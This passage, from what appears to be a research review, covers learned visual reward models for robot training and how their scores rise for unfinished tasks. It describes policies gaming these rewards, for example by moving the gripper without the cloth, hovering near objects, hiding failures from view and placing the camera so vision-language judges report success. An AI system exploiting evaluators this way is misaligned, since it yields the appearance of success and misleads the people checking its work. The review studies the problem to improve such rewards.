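# Learned visual rewards that track appearance instead of task completion

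## What a reward learned from video measures

A visual reward is a number, computed from camera images, that rates how well a robot is doing a task. Researchers use visual rewards to train robots by trial and error. In recent years, many of these rewards have come from models trained on videos, usually of people or robots doing things successfully. These are called video-trained rewards, and their characteristic fault is that they can rise while the task remains unfinished.

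*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) describes an example from a real robot arm that had to grip a microwave's handle and pull the door open. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the arm pulled back anyway. A reward model trained on first-person videos of people still gave the attempt some positive reward. The robot's estimate of future reward, which it had learned from that model, showed no sign of the point where the attempt failed.

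The angle of the door determines whether this task is done. The physical facts that determine whether a task is done make up the task state. A camera image may show the task state, but it also shows the arm, the worktop and the lighting, and the model reduces the whole image to one number.

### Why anyone wants such a reward

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in question, adjusts a policy: the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does. The robot receives a reward r_t at each step t, and the algorithm changes the policy π so as to raise the expected total

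V^π = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ],

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer has some real objective in mind and must choose r so that the policy with the highest V^π also achieves it, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, spell out. The task enters the calculation only through r. If a missed pull earns reward, training makes missed pulls more frequent, unless the robot stumbles on something that pays better. Nor does a rising success rate rule this out. In a drawer task in *CriticHack* (2026), training against learned rewards raised successes together with wrong-object failures, attempts that do the instructed action to an object the instruction did not name.

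In a simulator, an engineer can read off a door's angle and reward the robot for increasing it, but a real kitchen has no such readout. Instead, a person usually labels each attempt or tunes a reward formula by hand for that task. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the slow spread of reinforcement learning on real robots to this labour. Rewarding only success is simpler, but then every attempt before the first success gets no reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, tried a success-only reward on a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and the robot solved none of them.

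Video of people handling objects is plentiful, but a robot cannot copy it directly, because it has no record of motor commands and a hand differs from a gripper. A reward learned from the video avoids both problems, because it needs only images and leaves the robot to find its own movements. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021), Chen, Nair and Finn added human clips to a small set of robot recordings and raised success in unfamiliar settings and tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022), Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined a reward from human video with a success signal and sped up training on simulated tasks by up to 18 times.

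### Three ways to get a number out of video

**Distance to a goal image.** The user supplies a goal image g, a picture of the finished task. A network φ turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that a computer can compare two images by the distance between their lists. For a current image o the score is

S(o;g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

which is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. The method of Ma and colleagues, known as VIP, pays the robot the change in this score from one frame to the next:

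R_t = S(o_{t+1};g) − S(o_t;g).

VIP trains φ on human video so that the distance to a clip's last frame tends to shrink smoothly as the clip plays. After that, φ stays fixed while the robot learns.

It helps to add the payments up. Leaving γ aside, the middle terms cancel, and an attempt that starts at image o_0 and ends at o_T earns

‖φ(o_0) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o_T) − φ(g)‖.

An attempt's total reward depends only on its first and last images. Suppose the first image is at distance 10 from the goal image, and the arm then draws back into the pose it has in the goal image, which reduces the distance to 6 while the door stays shut. The attempt earns a reward of 4 because the formula doesn't single out the door, and the distance reflects every difference from the goal image that φ encodes.

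**Elapsed time, or time remaining.** A recording of a successful attempt comes with free labels, namely its frame numbers. Frame t of a clip with T frames gets the label

p_t = t/T,

and a model learns to predict that label from the images, often with the instruction as a second input. The prediction is an estimate of progress, from 0 to 1. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this target for expert demonstrations. In a 100-frame clip of someone opening a microwave, frame 50 gets 0.5 whether or not the door has begun to move.

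The other version counts the frames still to go. Alakuijala and colleagues train a network d_θ on pairs of frames from the same clip, s_t and a frame δ steps later, by minimising

Σ ( d_θ(s_t, s_{t+δ}) − δ )²

over all clips, all starting frames and all later frames. Any later frame can therefore play the part of the goal image. When the robot practises, its reward is

r = −max(0, d(s_{t+1}, g) − d(g, g)) / c,

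with c a scaling constant. The term d(g, g) looks as if it should be zero. It often is not, because people in untrimmed clips idle after they finish, and the network learns to predict some remaining time even from a finished scene. This reward charges the robot for the remaining distance at every step, where VIP pays for the reduction. Alakuijala and colleagues tried both and found that the charge worked better, possibly because it was less noisy.

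**A vision-language model's judgement.** A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text or scores. Given the frames of an attempt and an instruction ℓ, it can return a completion percentage for each frame:

v_1, …, v_T = VLM(o_1, …, o_T; ℓ).

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called GVL. GVL shuffles the frames first because a VLM that received them in order tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reprints, warns that the robot's level of expertise is unknown and asks for a negative percentage if a frame shows less progress than the initial scene.

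A VLM can also judge the attempt as a whole. Lee and colleagues train one to give a single grade at the end,

r = VLM(o_1, …, o_T; ℓ) ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5},

where 1 means that the final state shows no change relevant to the goal and 5 means that it meets every requirement. TOPReward, one of the methods that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey, puts a question about completion to a VLM and takes as the reward the probability of the answer "true".

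All three forms base their scale for progress on time in a successful recording. Ma and colleagues define the value GVL should return as 0 in the initial scene, 1 when the goal is met, and t/T along an expert's video. VIP's distance stands in for the number of steps left. This convention is reasonable for successful recordings, but t/T also rises during a failed attempt, when there is no reason to treat it as a measure of progress.

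The forms appeared roughly in the order given here. The 2021 system of Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether two videos show the same task and used its similarity score as the reward, but it still needed some robot recordings. In 2022, VIP and the time-remaining model learned one distance for many tasks from human video alone. GVL replaced training with prompting in 2024. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) returned to training on robot data. It learned a reward from a small set of demonstrations and used language instructions to apply it to tasks that had no demonstrations. The 2026 models, including RoboReward and Robometer, are VLMs trained further on recordings from many kinds of robot, and their builders intend them to work across robots and tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that build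 on large pretrained models.

### What the recordings contain

Three collections of human video recur in this work. For Something-Something, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gathered more than 100,000 short clips under 174 caption templates such as "Picking [something] up". The second version, on which Alakuijala and colleagues trained, has 220,847 clips of about four seconds each, mostly from handheld devices, so the camera moves. EPIC-Kitchens is less staged. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, asked 32 people to start recording whenever they entered their own kitchens, and collected 55 hours of video with 39,600 labelled action segments. A later edition has more than 100 hours and 89,977 segments. Participants wore the cameras on their heads, and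 the review *Continuous Human Action Recognition for Human-Machine Interaction* (2022) notes that the hand sometimes hides the region that matters, or the action moves out of frame. Ego4D, introduced by Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021), is the largest of the three, with 3,000 hours of first-person video from around the world, and it supplied VIP's training clips.

Robot recordings have since reached a comparable scale. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pools more than a million trajectories (recorded attempts) from 22 types of robot.

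Nearly all of this material shows success. Verghese and Atkeson note this about human video, and Liang and colleagues note it in their survey about the large robot collections, which have few examples near the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour. When Lee and colleagues drew on Open X-Embodiment, they gave every original episode the top grade of 5 because all of them were demonstrations. Some newer training sets, including Robometer's, add failed attempts on purpose.

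In each successful microwave clip that a model learns from, a hand reaches the handle, the arm comes back, the door swings and time passes. Only the swing of the door belongs to the task state. The rest are cues, which are visible things that usually accompany completion but are not completion. (Passing time is not visible in a single image, but a model that receives a sequence of frames can infer it from their order.) A model that predicted t/T from the position of the arm alone could do about as well on these clips as one that tracked the door, so training error does little to favor the second. A shortcut is a model's reliance on a cue because the cue predicted the training label well enough. Ma and colleagues observed one directly when VLMs returned rising percentages for frames shown in order.

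When the robot misses the handle, its arm moves much as it would in a successful attempt, but the door stays shut. Video clips that show only successes contain no near-misses like this, while a robot in training produces many. Verghese and Atkeson's initial policy opened the door in 9 of 20 attempts, so more than half of the attempts the reward first had to score were failures.

It is less certain which cue affected the reward in this example, because the comparison of reward curves for a success and a failure did not vary the arm and the door separately. VIP scores one image at a time, so the cue must be visible in a still image, and the position of the arm is the obvious candidate.

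### One score, three questions

People use the same reward value to judge whether a task is done, how far along it is, and which of two attempts is better. Liang and colleagues sort their 114 methods largely by these uses, and add a category for estimates of what remains, such as the seconds to completion or the reward still to come. Robometer uses one network but has a separate output for each of the three uses. It produces a progress value and a success prediction for each frame and, given two videos, a preference between them.

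Some uses of a learned reward require more of the score than others. Picking the best of several attempts only requires the score to rank them correctly. Deciding when to stop requires it to cross a threshold when the task is done and not before. Guiding a policy step by step is harder, because small changes in the score have to match small changes in the task, including steps backward. Zhang and colleagues add that progress can depend on history. If the task is to put a bowl in the microwave and shut the door, the closed microwave looks much the same before the task as after it.

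Suppose, again with invented scores, that the reward is 0.9 for really opening the door, 0.6 for the missed pull and 0.1 for an arm that never moved. The ranking is fine, since the real opening comes first. The scores are doubtful as estimates of progress, because the missed pull might deserve some credit for reaching towards the handle, but hardly for more than half the task. If scores above 0.5 count as success, the missed pull is a false positive, a failed attempt that received a high reward.

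How high a reward must be to matter depends on how it is used. The attempt in the real microwave case got a modest reward, so a filter that kept only top-scoring attempts might have discarded it. But a learning robot compares that reward with what its other attempts get, and when most of those also fail, a modest reward can be enough to influence what it learns.

Builders still train reward models to predict progress partly because this can produce better policies than predicting success. In three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues trained reward models to predict either success or progress, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success did markedly worse.

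## Cues that raise the reward while the task is undone

The robot that missed the microwave handle still received a reward, most likely because of the position of its arm. Results from other models and tasks also point to arm position as a cue. Researchers have also raised concerns about camera movement, objects not visible to the camera, and scenes that look like the finished task. The evidence on those is less complete, and some of it concerns a slightly different question.

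The cleanest way to show that a cue raises a reward is to change only that cue, but few experiments do this. More often, researchers train a robot on the reward, observe what it learns to do, and infer which cue must have raised the reward. This is useful evidence because training searches fairly thoroughly for whatever raises the reward. The evidence is weak when the robot merely fails, since robots also fail under good rewards, but much stronger when the robot settles on one odd behaviour.

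### The position of the hand or gripper

Alakuijala and colleagues call their time-remaining model HOLD. In one test, a simulated arm had to push a puck to its position in a goal image. Without the success signal that normally accompanied the learned reward, the robot quickly learned to move its gripper to the gripper's position in the goal image, without regard to the puck. They describe this as the single prominent failure. A reward that was merely noisy would more likely have produced a mixture of failures.

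A drawer task failed in the same way. The robot had 200 steps to work its gripper into the handle and then pull. When its only goal image showed the open drawer, the robot got stuck matching the arm's position in that image and needed an intermediate goal image to get further.

Alakuijala and colleagues base their explanation on what the network had to predict, the number of frames between two images. They take this explanation from Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), who suggested in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* that a learned distance is likely to rely too heavily on the fully actuated parts of a scene, meaning the parts that the robot's motors control directly. These include the arm but not a puck, which moves only while something pushes it.

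An invented clip shows how large the incentive can be. Over 100 frames, a hand moves steadily across a table, and between frames 60 and 90 it pushes a cup. A model that sees only the hand can tell every frame from every other, so it can predict the frame number exactly. A model that sees only the cup cannot tell the first 60 frames apart, and its best guess for all of them is about frame 30. It has the same trouble with the last ten. Since frame numbers spread evenly over n frames have a variance of about n²/12, its mean squared error is roughly

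0.6 × 60²/12 + 0.1 × 10²/12 ≈ 181,

or a typical error of 13 frames. Once a model has the hand, adding the cup improves nothing, because there is no error left to remove. Real hands pause and double back, so in real clips the cup would help somewhat. But a network can get most of the way to a good training score without it.

Tian and colleagues offered the idea as an intuition behind a design choice. They were learning a distance from a robot's random movements, and they wanted training pairs in which the arm hardly differed but the objects probably did. In their hardest test tasks, the arm has to move away from its final position before it can shift the object, so a distance that followed the arm would mislead a robot most there. Their method beat earlier ones by the widest margin on those tasks, which fits the intuition, though it also differed from the earlier methods in other ways.

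HOLD also suggests that the cue can do harm when the learned reward is weighted too heavily. Alakuijala and colleagues normally divided the learned reward by 45, the average number of frames in a training clip. When they divided it by 10 instead, making it count four and a half times as much relative to the success signal, the pushing robot improved fastest at first. Later its performance became less stable and dropped for a while, apparently because the policy was fitting the learned reward at the expense of success.

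HOLD succeeded in a different simulated task, closing a drawer, where it trained the robot without any success signal in about 22,000 steps. This probably worked because the gripper can hardly reach its position in a picture of a closed drawer without pushing the drawer shut, whereas in the puck task it can reach its final position and leave the puck behind. Anyone choosing a goal image can check whether the arm could reach the pose shown without doing the task. If it could, a reward that tracks the arm will be high even when the task is undone.

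VIP, the goal-image reward from Ma and colleagues, was trained with a different method and on different video, but it has a similar record. Verghese and Atkeson tested it on a real robot arm. They first trained a policy on 10 demonstrations of a task, then let the robot practise for 100 attempts, which took about an hour, and repeated this three times per task. With VIP as the reward, average success fell after practice from 45% to 23% on the microwave task, from 45% to 8% on folding a cloth, and from 40% to 22% on wiping a counter. Their own reward, based on the motion of objects, raised average success on all three tasks.

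The cause is easier to see in the cloth task than in those averages, especially since the microwave runs varied enormously. The robot had to grasp one corner of a square cloth, lift it, carry it to the opposite corner and put it down. The goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to skip the grasp, move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that the reward had tracked the robot's position rather than the fold.

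This behaviour is unsurprising, since VIP's rewards add up to a total that depends only on the first and last images. Moving the gripper alone to the far corner immediately makes the arm match the goal image. Carrying the cloth there makes both the arm and the cloth match, which yields more reward if the embedding is sensitive enough to the cloth, but it requires a successful grasp, and a robot that is still learning often fails at this. Moving the gripper alone therefore gives a smaller but much more reliable reward.

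The missed microwave handle is a different kind of evidence because it concerns the reward itself as well as the resulting behaviour. VIP's error carried over into the robot's estimate of future reward, which stayed moderate after the miss. Verghese and Atkeson think this is probably why the robot repeatedly improved and then lost the improvement over the training runs.

VIP measures more than the arm. When Ma and colleagues used it to guide a search over action sequences in a simulated kitchen, the search reduced the error in both the objects' positions and the arm's across a wide range of tasks and camera views. If the embedding had carried no information about objects, their positions would have improved only by chance.

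VIP even helped a real robot fold a towel. Ma and colleagues reported 9 successes in 10 trials, against 2 in 10 for a policy that copied the same recordings without the reward. Unlike in the cloth experiment, the robot did not practise. It learned from about 20 successful recordings, and VIP's reward only set how strongly it copied each step. The hand and the towel arrived together in every recording. A reward can be good enough to pick out the useful steps of a successful fold and still fail once a robot discovers that it can raise the reward by moving its hand without the towel.

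Vision-language models (VLMs) make related mistakes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM that writes out its reasoning about each moment of a video before estimating progress. They used it as the only reward for robots that began with random movements, and compared it with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro in the same role. They then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure one main cause.

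| Main cause of the error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on an appearance consistent with the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Perceived a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
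| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The third row matters most here. Its typical cases are a gripper near a handle that the robot has not pulled, and an object lined up with a receptacle but not released. The four models differ by only six percentage points, which is too little to rank them in a review of this size. The row probably understates the problem for the general-purpose models. Schroeder and colleagues list mistaking nearness for a grasp among the successes that had not happened, so some errors caused by the gripper's position are counted in the fourth row.

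SOLE-R1's errors of this type usually raised the progress score only to a moderate level. Its more common errors, in the first two rows, tended to keep the score too low, which slows learning but doesn't reward the robot for leaving the task undone.

These percentages are shares of failures, based on a reviewer's opinion of what misled the model, and they don't measure how much a gripper near a handle adds to the score. In a separate comparison, when Schroeder and colleagues left realistic failed attempts out of the robot videos, robots learned to exploit the resulting reward by hovering near objects and lining up poses, among other things.

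### Camera motion

A network trained to predict the time between two frames of head-mounted video can do fairly well by comparing their backgrounds, because people turn towards what they are about to do. Someone fetching milk looks at the worktop, turns to the fridge, then leans in. In a short clip like this, two frames far apart in time usually share less background than two neighbouring frames, so the network can estimate the gap even if it cannot detect the milk. Handheld phone video provides a similar but weaker cue, because the phone drifts and follows the action.

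VIP could easily have learned to use the background as a cue for progress. Ma and colleagues trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, each 10 to 150 frames long. They took random stretches of these clips and treated the last frame of each stretch as the goal. By the end of a stretch, the camera wearer's head has often turned to its final direction, so the late frames resemble the goal in background as well as in content. They also cropped the images at random, a standard way to discourage a network from relying on exact positions, but they used the same crop for every frame of a stretch, so the background still shifted from frame to frame.

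Whether VIP or HOLD learned to use that shift is harder to say. Verghese and Atkeson took a precaution against it when they built their own reward, which learns how points on an object move from one video frame to the next. They tracked points on the background as well, and subtracted the average background movement:

corrected movement = movement of the point − average movement of the background.

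Suppose a camera pan shifts the whole background 8 pixels to the right while a point on a microwave door moves 11. Subtracting the average background motion leaves 3 pixels of motion for the door and none for the background. This correction is approximate because a camera that travels sideways shifts near objects more than distant ones, and one average cannot cancel both. The correction shows that the researchers expected camera motion to be a problem in first-person video, but it does not measure how much a reward rises when the camera moves.

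Camera motion can't explain the microwave or cloth rewards either, because Verghese and Atkeson computed both from a fixed camera that looked over the robot's shoulder. A network may well have learned to treat a shifting background as progress, but the background doesn't shift when the camera is fixed. This error matters more when the robot drives around or the camera is on its wrist. With a wrist camera, arm motion and camera motion occur together, because the camera moves whenever the arm does.

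The closest thing to an observed case comes from the general-purpose VLMs that Schroeder and colleagues tested. Robots trained on these models' scores learned to position the camera or the objects so that the models rated the task a success with high confidence. Camera placement can evidently raise a score, but this result concerns where the camera ends up, and the models had not learned from elapsed time as VIP and HOLD did.

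Ma and colleagues counted how often VIP's distance to the final frame rose when it should have fallen. This happened at about 24% of steps in robot recordings from a fixed camera, and more often in Ego4D clips. But the Ego4D clips differ in more than the camera. Many don't show one task from beginning to end, so they may not progress steadily toward the last frame.

Isolating the effect of camera motion would require moving only the camera, ideally towards the viewpoint of the goal image, and leaving the scene untouched, so that any rise in reward could be attributed to the camera. None of these results comes from such a test, and for now the argument for camera motion rests mainly on how the training videos were made.

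### What the camera can see

The best-controlled evidence is on visibility and comes from RRM-Bench-1K, a set of test videos that Liang and colleagues published with their survey of robot reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of policies running on real robots, with up to three cameras on each attempt. Annotators recorded how the task state changed over time and separately judged whether each video showed enough to follow the task. They found that 715 videos did, 374 did in part and 28 did not.

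The benchmark asks a simple thing of an evaluator, its general name for anything that scores a video. Between one second and the next, did the task move forward or backward? Liang and colleagues compute an F1 score for the forward steps and another for the backward steps, then average the two. F1 combines precision P (the share of the evaluator's answers of a given kind that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

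F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for forward steps and for all other steps. It is useful here because 90.2% of the scored steps go forward. An evaluator that always answers "forward" gets an F1 of about 0.95 on those steps and 0 on the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.474.

For 347 videos with a poor view, the benchmark also has a good view of the same attempt. Both versions cover the same seconds and have the same correct answers, so they differ only in the camera. The poor view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators in this comparison, by at least 0.04 for 15 of them.

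| Evaluator | What it returns | Good view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | Time remaining | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Robometer-4B | Progress for each frame | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RoboReward-4B | A grade from 1 to 5 | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | A completion percentage for each frame | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | A completion percentage for each frame | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| SOLE-R1 | Progress with written reasoning | 0.494 | 0.498 |

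This is good evidence that hiding the object makes scores less accurate, but it is less clear that the scores become too high, since macro-F1 counts mistakes in both directions. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. The front camera showed everything, while the wrist camera showed only the front of the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. Using the wrist-view score as a reward would penalize the robot for a finished task. A version of another model, Robo-Dopamine, gave a higher final score from the wrist view.

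Liang and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose VLMs on 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing of the task. They gave the models pairs of images one second apart and asked which way the task had moved. Six of the seven answered "forward" in 55% to 99% of cases.

Much of the false progress these models reported came from the prompt, which made them choose between forward and backward and allowed no answer such as "unchanged" or "cannot tell". When the same models received the whole video and could give successive frames the same percentage, their scores stayed almost flat, and they reported a forward step at most 7.2% of the time.

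The specialised reward models Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 reported forward steps 60% to 66% of the time on the same 22 views, although their scores could have stayed unchanged. The task was not directly visible, so something else must have changed the scores, perhaps the arm's motion or the video's increasing length. These three models tend to report progress even when there is none. They reported a forward step 51% to 72% of the time when the task state was actually getting worse, and an empty view seems to leave this tendency largely in place.

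Builders cannot easily filter out such cases because no evaluator in the study could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. A reward model returns a number even when the camera is blocked.

The SOLE-R1 experiments show how a robot in training can exploit this. Schroeder and colleagues found that general-purpose VLMs sometimes mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for one the robot had lifted. When they trained their own model without examples of realistic failures, robots learned, among other tricks, to hide their failures from view. These observations come from watching robots and reading model outputs, so they lack the control of the paired videos. But they show that a score can rise because something is out of sight, which the paired videos did not establish.

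Extra camera views help some models. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine have separate inputs for three cameras, and on attempts recorded with three cameras, the extra views raised their macro-F1 by 0.072 to 0.101. SOLE-R1, which takes two cameras, gained 0.048. All five models did better with a poor main view plus the other cameras than with a good view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, gained nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing pairs of moments, went from 0.635 with one view to 0.727 with three. It also beat a majority vote over its own separate judgments of the three views, so it was combining information across views.

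Some of Robo-Dopamine's gain from extra cameras may be an artefact. With only one view available, Liang and colleagues had to feed the same picture into all three inputs. The model was not built for this, which may have lowered the single-view score against which the gain was measured.

The order of the cameras also affects the answers. On 18 recorded scenes, Liang and colleagues swapped which camera filled the main input. Because some models vary a little from run to run, they also reran the model with nothing changed as a control. For all seven evaluators that took several views, the swap changed more answers than the rerun did, and agreement with the original answers was 10 to 49 percentage points lower. The swap leaves the scene itself unchanged, so it is an easy check on any reward that uses several cameras.

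A reward based on a goal image can depend on the camera in the same way. Ma and colleagues compared VIP's rewards with hand-designed rewards based on the simulator's true state, using 12 kitchen tasks and three fixed cameras. The two were highly correlated from at least one camera on 8 tasks, but from none on the other 4. Success from one angle therefore doesn't show that VIP will work from another.

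### Resemblance to the finished scene

The last cue is overall similarity between a picture of the attempt and a picture of the finished task. It is the hardest to identify because it belongs to no particular object. When the two pictures look alike overall, a score based on that similarity will be high even if the one detail that matters is wrong.

The crudest example is the negative pixel-by-pixel distance to the goal image, which Alakuijala and colleagues tried as a reward together with the success signal. The robot learned to push the puck sooner than with the success signal alone, but it needed many more attempts than with HOLD and did not reliably learn the drawer task. This is roughly what one would expect, because the arm and the background in a typical image fill far more pixels than the few centimetres by which a drawer has opened.

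The problem can persist even with better image networks. Ma and colleagues compared VIP with several other networks used as rewards in the same way. These included R3M, trained on captioned Ego4D video, and networks trained on still photographs, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. In recordings of a real robot succeeding at its task, the distance to the final image should shrink more or less steadily, but it grew at about 44% of steps with CLIP, 32% with R3M and 24% with VIP.

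If the distance to the goal image grows during a successful attempt, the error is harmless in the sense that it only withholds reward the robot should have received. The search experiment in the simulated kitchen is more informative about false positives. At each step, a program proposed 32 short sequences of actions, tried them all in the simulator and favored those whose last image was closest to the goal image. Ma and colleagues then let the program try more sequences, which gave it a better chance of finding an image with a short distance. If a short distance means that the task is nearly done, trying more sequences should raise the success rate.

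With VIP, stronger search raised success from about 30% to 44% in the easier version of the tasks. With R3M and a standard network trained on photographs, it often lowered success. The program was apparently getting better at finding images that scored well but did not show finished tasks. Ma and colleagues also conclude that stronger search was exploiting flaws in the reward.

The position of the arm alone doesn't explain this failure. With several of the weaker networks, the search on average left the arm further from its pose in the goal image than when it started. If the embedding had mainly tracked the arm, the search should at least have moved the arm to the right place. Evidently, two images can be close together in an embedding for reasons unrelated to anything a person would call progress. One limit of the experiment is that nobody identified which visual features were responsible.

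Training on video of people is not enough by itself to produce a good reward. R3M learned from the same Ego4D video as VIP, and Ma and colleagues trained two more networks on it with other methods. All three did far worse than VIP as rewards, although one improved with more search.

Scores can also compare an image with words. A typical method turns the current image o and the instruction ℓ into embeddings and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

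similarity = φ(o) · ψ(ℓ) / ( ‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(ℓ)‖ ),

where φ is the network for images and ψ the one for text. The weak point is easy to see. For the instruction "open the microwave", an image with a microwave in it already matches most of the sentence, and the angle of the door may change the similarity very little.

Liang and colleagues describe several such rewards. VLM-RM scores how well an image fits a description, LIV places images and language goals in a shared embedding, and RoboCLIP uses similarity to a task description or a demonstration. Schroeder and colleagues tried LIV, among other rewards, on robots starting from random movements, and it produced almost no successes on any of the 40 tasks. Most of the specialised rewards in the comparison did nearly as badly, and a robot can fail as easily from a flat or noisy reward as from one that favours the wrong thing, so the microwave argument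 remains plausible but untested.

A result from SOLE-R1 suggests that broader training reduces the reliance on overall appearance. Schroeder and colleagues retrained their model without its general exercises in spatial reasoning and in comparing images over time. The retrained model was more sensitive to changes in viewpoint and surface texture, and robots could more easily produce scenes that looked like success while the task remained undone. Only the exercises were removed, so their absence is a credible cause. However, the result describes a broad tendency of the model and does not separate the effects of viewpoint, texture and blocked views.

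The table compares the cues. Its last column rates the evidence that each cue raises the reward for an unfinished task, which is a narrower claim than saying the cue makes the reward inaccurate.

| Cue | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hand or gripper | Under HOLD, a robot matched the gripper's goal position and left the puck. It got stuck in the same way on a drawer. VIP rewarded a missed microwave handle and led one run to skip grasping the cloth. Reviewers put 15% of SOLE-R1's failures, and 18% to 21% of other VLMs', down to goal-like appearance. | Strong. Different models show it, in simulation and on a real robot, although no experiment moved the arm and the object separately. |
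| Camera motion | Background shifts go with elapsed time in head-mounted and handheld video. One reward subtracts them as a precaution. Robots trained on general-purpose VLMs learned to place the camera so that the task looked done. | Weak. The mechanism is plausible, but these results do not isolate it. |
| Hidden object | A poor view lowered accuracy for 24 of 26 evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K. Some specialised models reported progress when they could see nothing of the task. General-purpose VLMs took a hidden object for a lifted one. | Moderate. Paired videos firmly establish the loss of accuracy, but the errors go both ways. |
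| Resemblance to a goal image | With R3M and a photograph-trained network, a stronger search for images close to the goal often produced fewer successes. | Moderate. The reward clearly paid for unfinished tasks, but the features responsible are unknown. |
| Similarity between image and text | LIV produced almost no successes as the only reward. | Weak. The robots failed, but the result does not show why. |

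## High scores for failed attempts that look like success

A missed handle is only one sort of near-miss, and a reward that catches it may still pay for others.

Sometimes the robot makes the right motion without the right effect. In a drawer task that Lee and colleagues ran on a real arm, the gripper toppled to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. A robot can also complete the motion on the wrong object, for example by opening the top drawer when told to open the middle one. Or it can leave the right object in the wrong place. In the same experiments, a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel was still holding it above the towel when the video ended. A robot can also undo its own progress. In an example from Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, an arm carried a marker towards a pen holder and then dropped it.

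The reward model needs a different ability to detect each of these failures. For the missed handle, it has to check whether the drawer moved. For the wrong drawer, it has to match the word "middle" to one of several similar drawer fronts. The monkey is only slightly too high, and a camera looking down may hardly show the gap. For the dropped marker, the score has to fall, but a model trained only on t/T never sees a falling score in training. Robometer's progress estimate dropped sharply when the marker fell, while RoboReward's stayed high. Liang and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their own model, so it is weak evidence of how often either model gets such cases right.

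### Errors by a model built for robots

Lee and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind trained on robot data and designed for tasks such as estimating progress. The model graded attempts on RoboReward's scale of 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to both the attempt that left the drawer shut and the one that left the monkey above the towel. It gave a 2 to another attempt in which the robot opened the drawer. A robot trained on the two drawer grades would favor the missed pull.

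Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video in great detail. It described the static scene correctly, including the handle on the box and the can of green beans behind it. But it wrote that the gripper closed on the handle of the shut drawer and pulled back, "dragging the wooden box with it by the handle". It also described the gripper placing the monkey on the cloth. For the drawer that did open, the description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp it", and left out the pull.

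Lee and colleagues suggest that in the missed pull the model inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. That would explain both grades of 5. It can't explain the 2, because the drawer opens in the typical sequence, and they attribute that error to poor tracking of events late in the video. The descriptions came from a separate prompt, so the model may not have inferred the same events while grading, but each description matches its grade.

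To see how such errors affect the learned behavior, they trained a robot on both tasks with three rewards and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgement of success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with the Gemini reward barely improved the robot's performance on the monkey task, but on the drawer task successes rose from 2 in 20 to 9 in 20. A reward can therefore make glaring mistakes and still be right often enough to help.

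Newer models make such mistakes too. Liang and colleagues tested models on 33 attempts in RRM-Bench-1K that completed none of the task. The share of these attempts that scored at least as high as a typical success ranged from 15% with GPT-6.1 Sol to 76% with one specialised model.

### How a good average hides the hard failures

*CriticHack* examines many more wrong-object failures. In its simulated drawer task, a robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't manage that but pulled the upper drawer, which started partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. Before any training on a learned reward, the initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer in 72 (14.1%) and failed in some other way in 352. Robometer then estimated each attempt's probability of success from eight frames.

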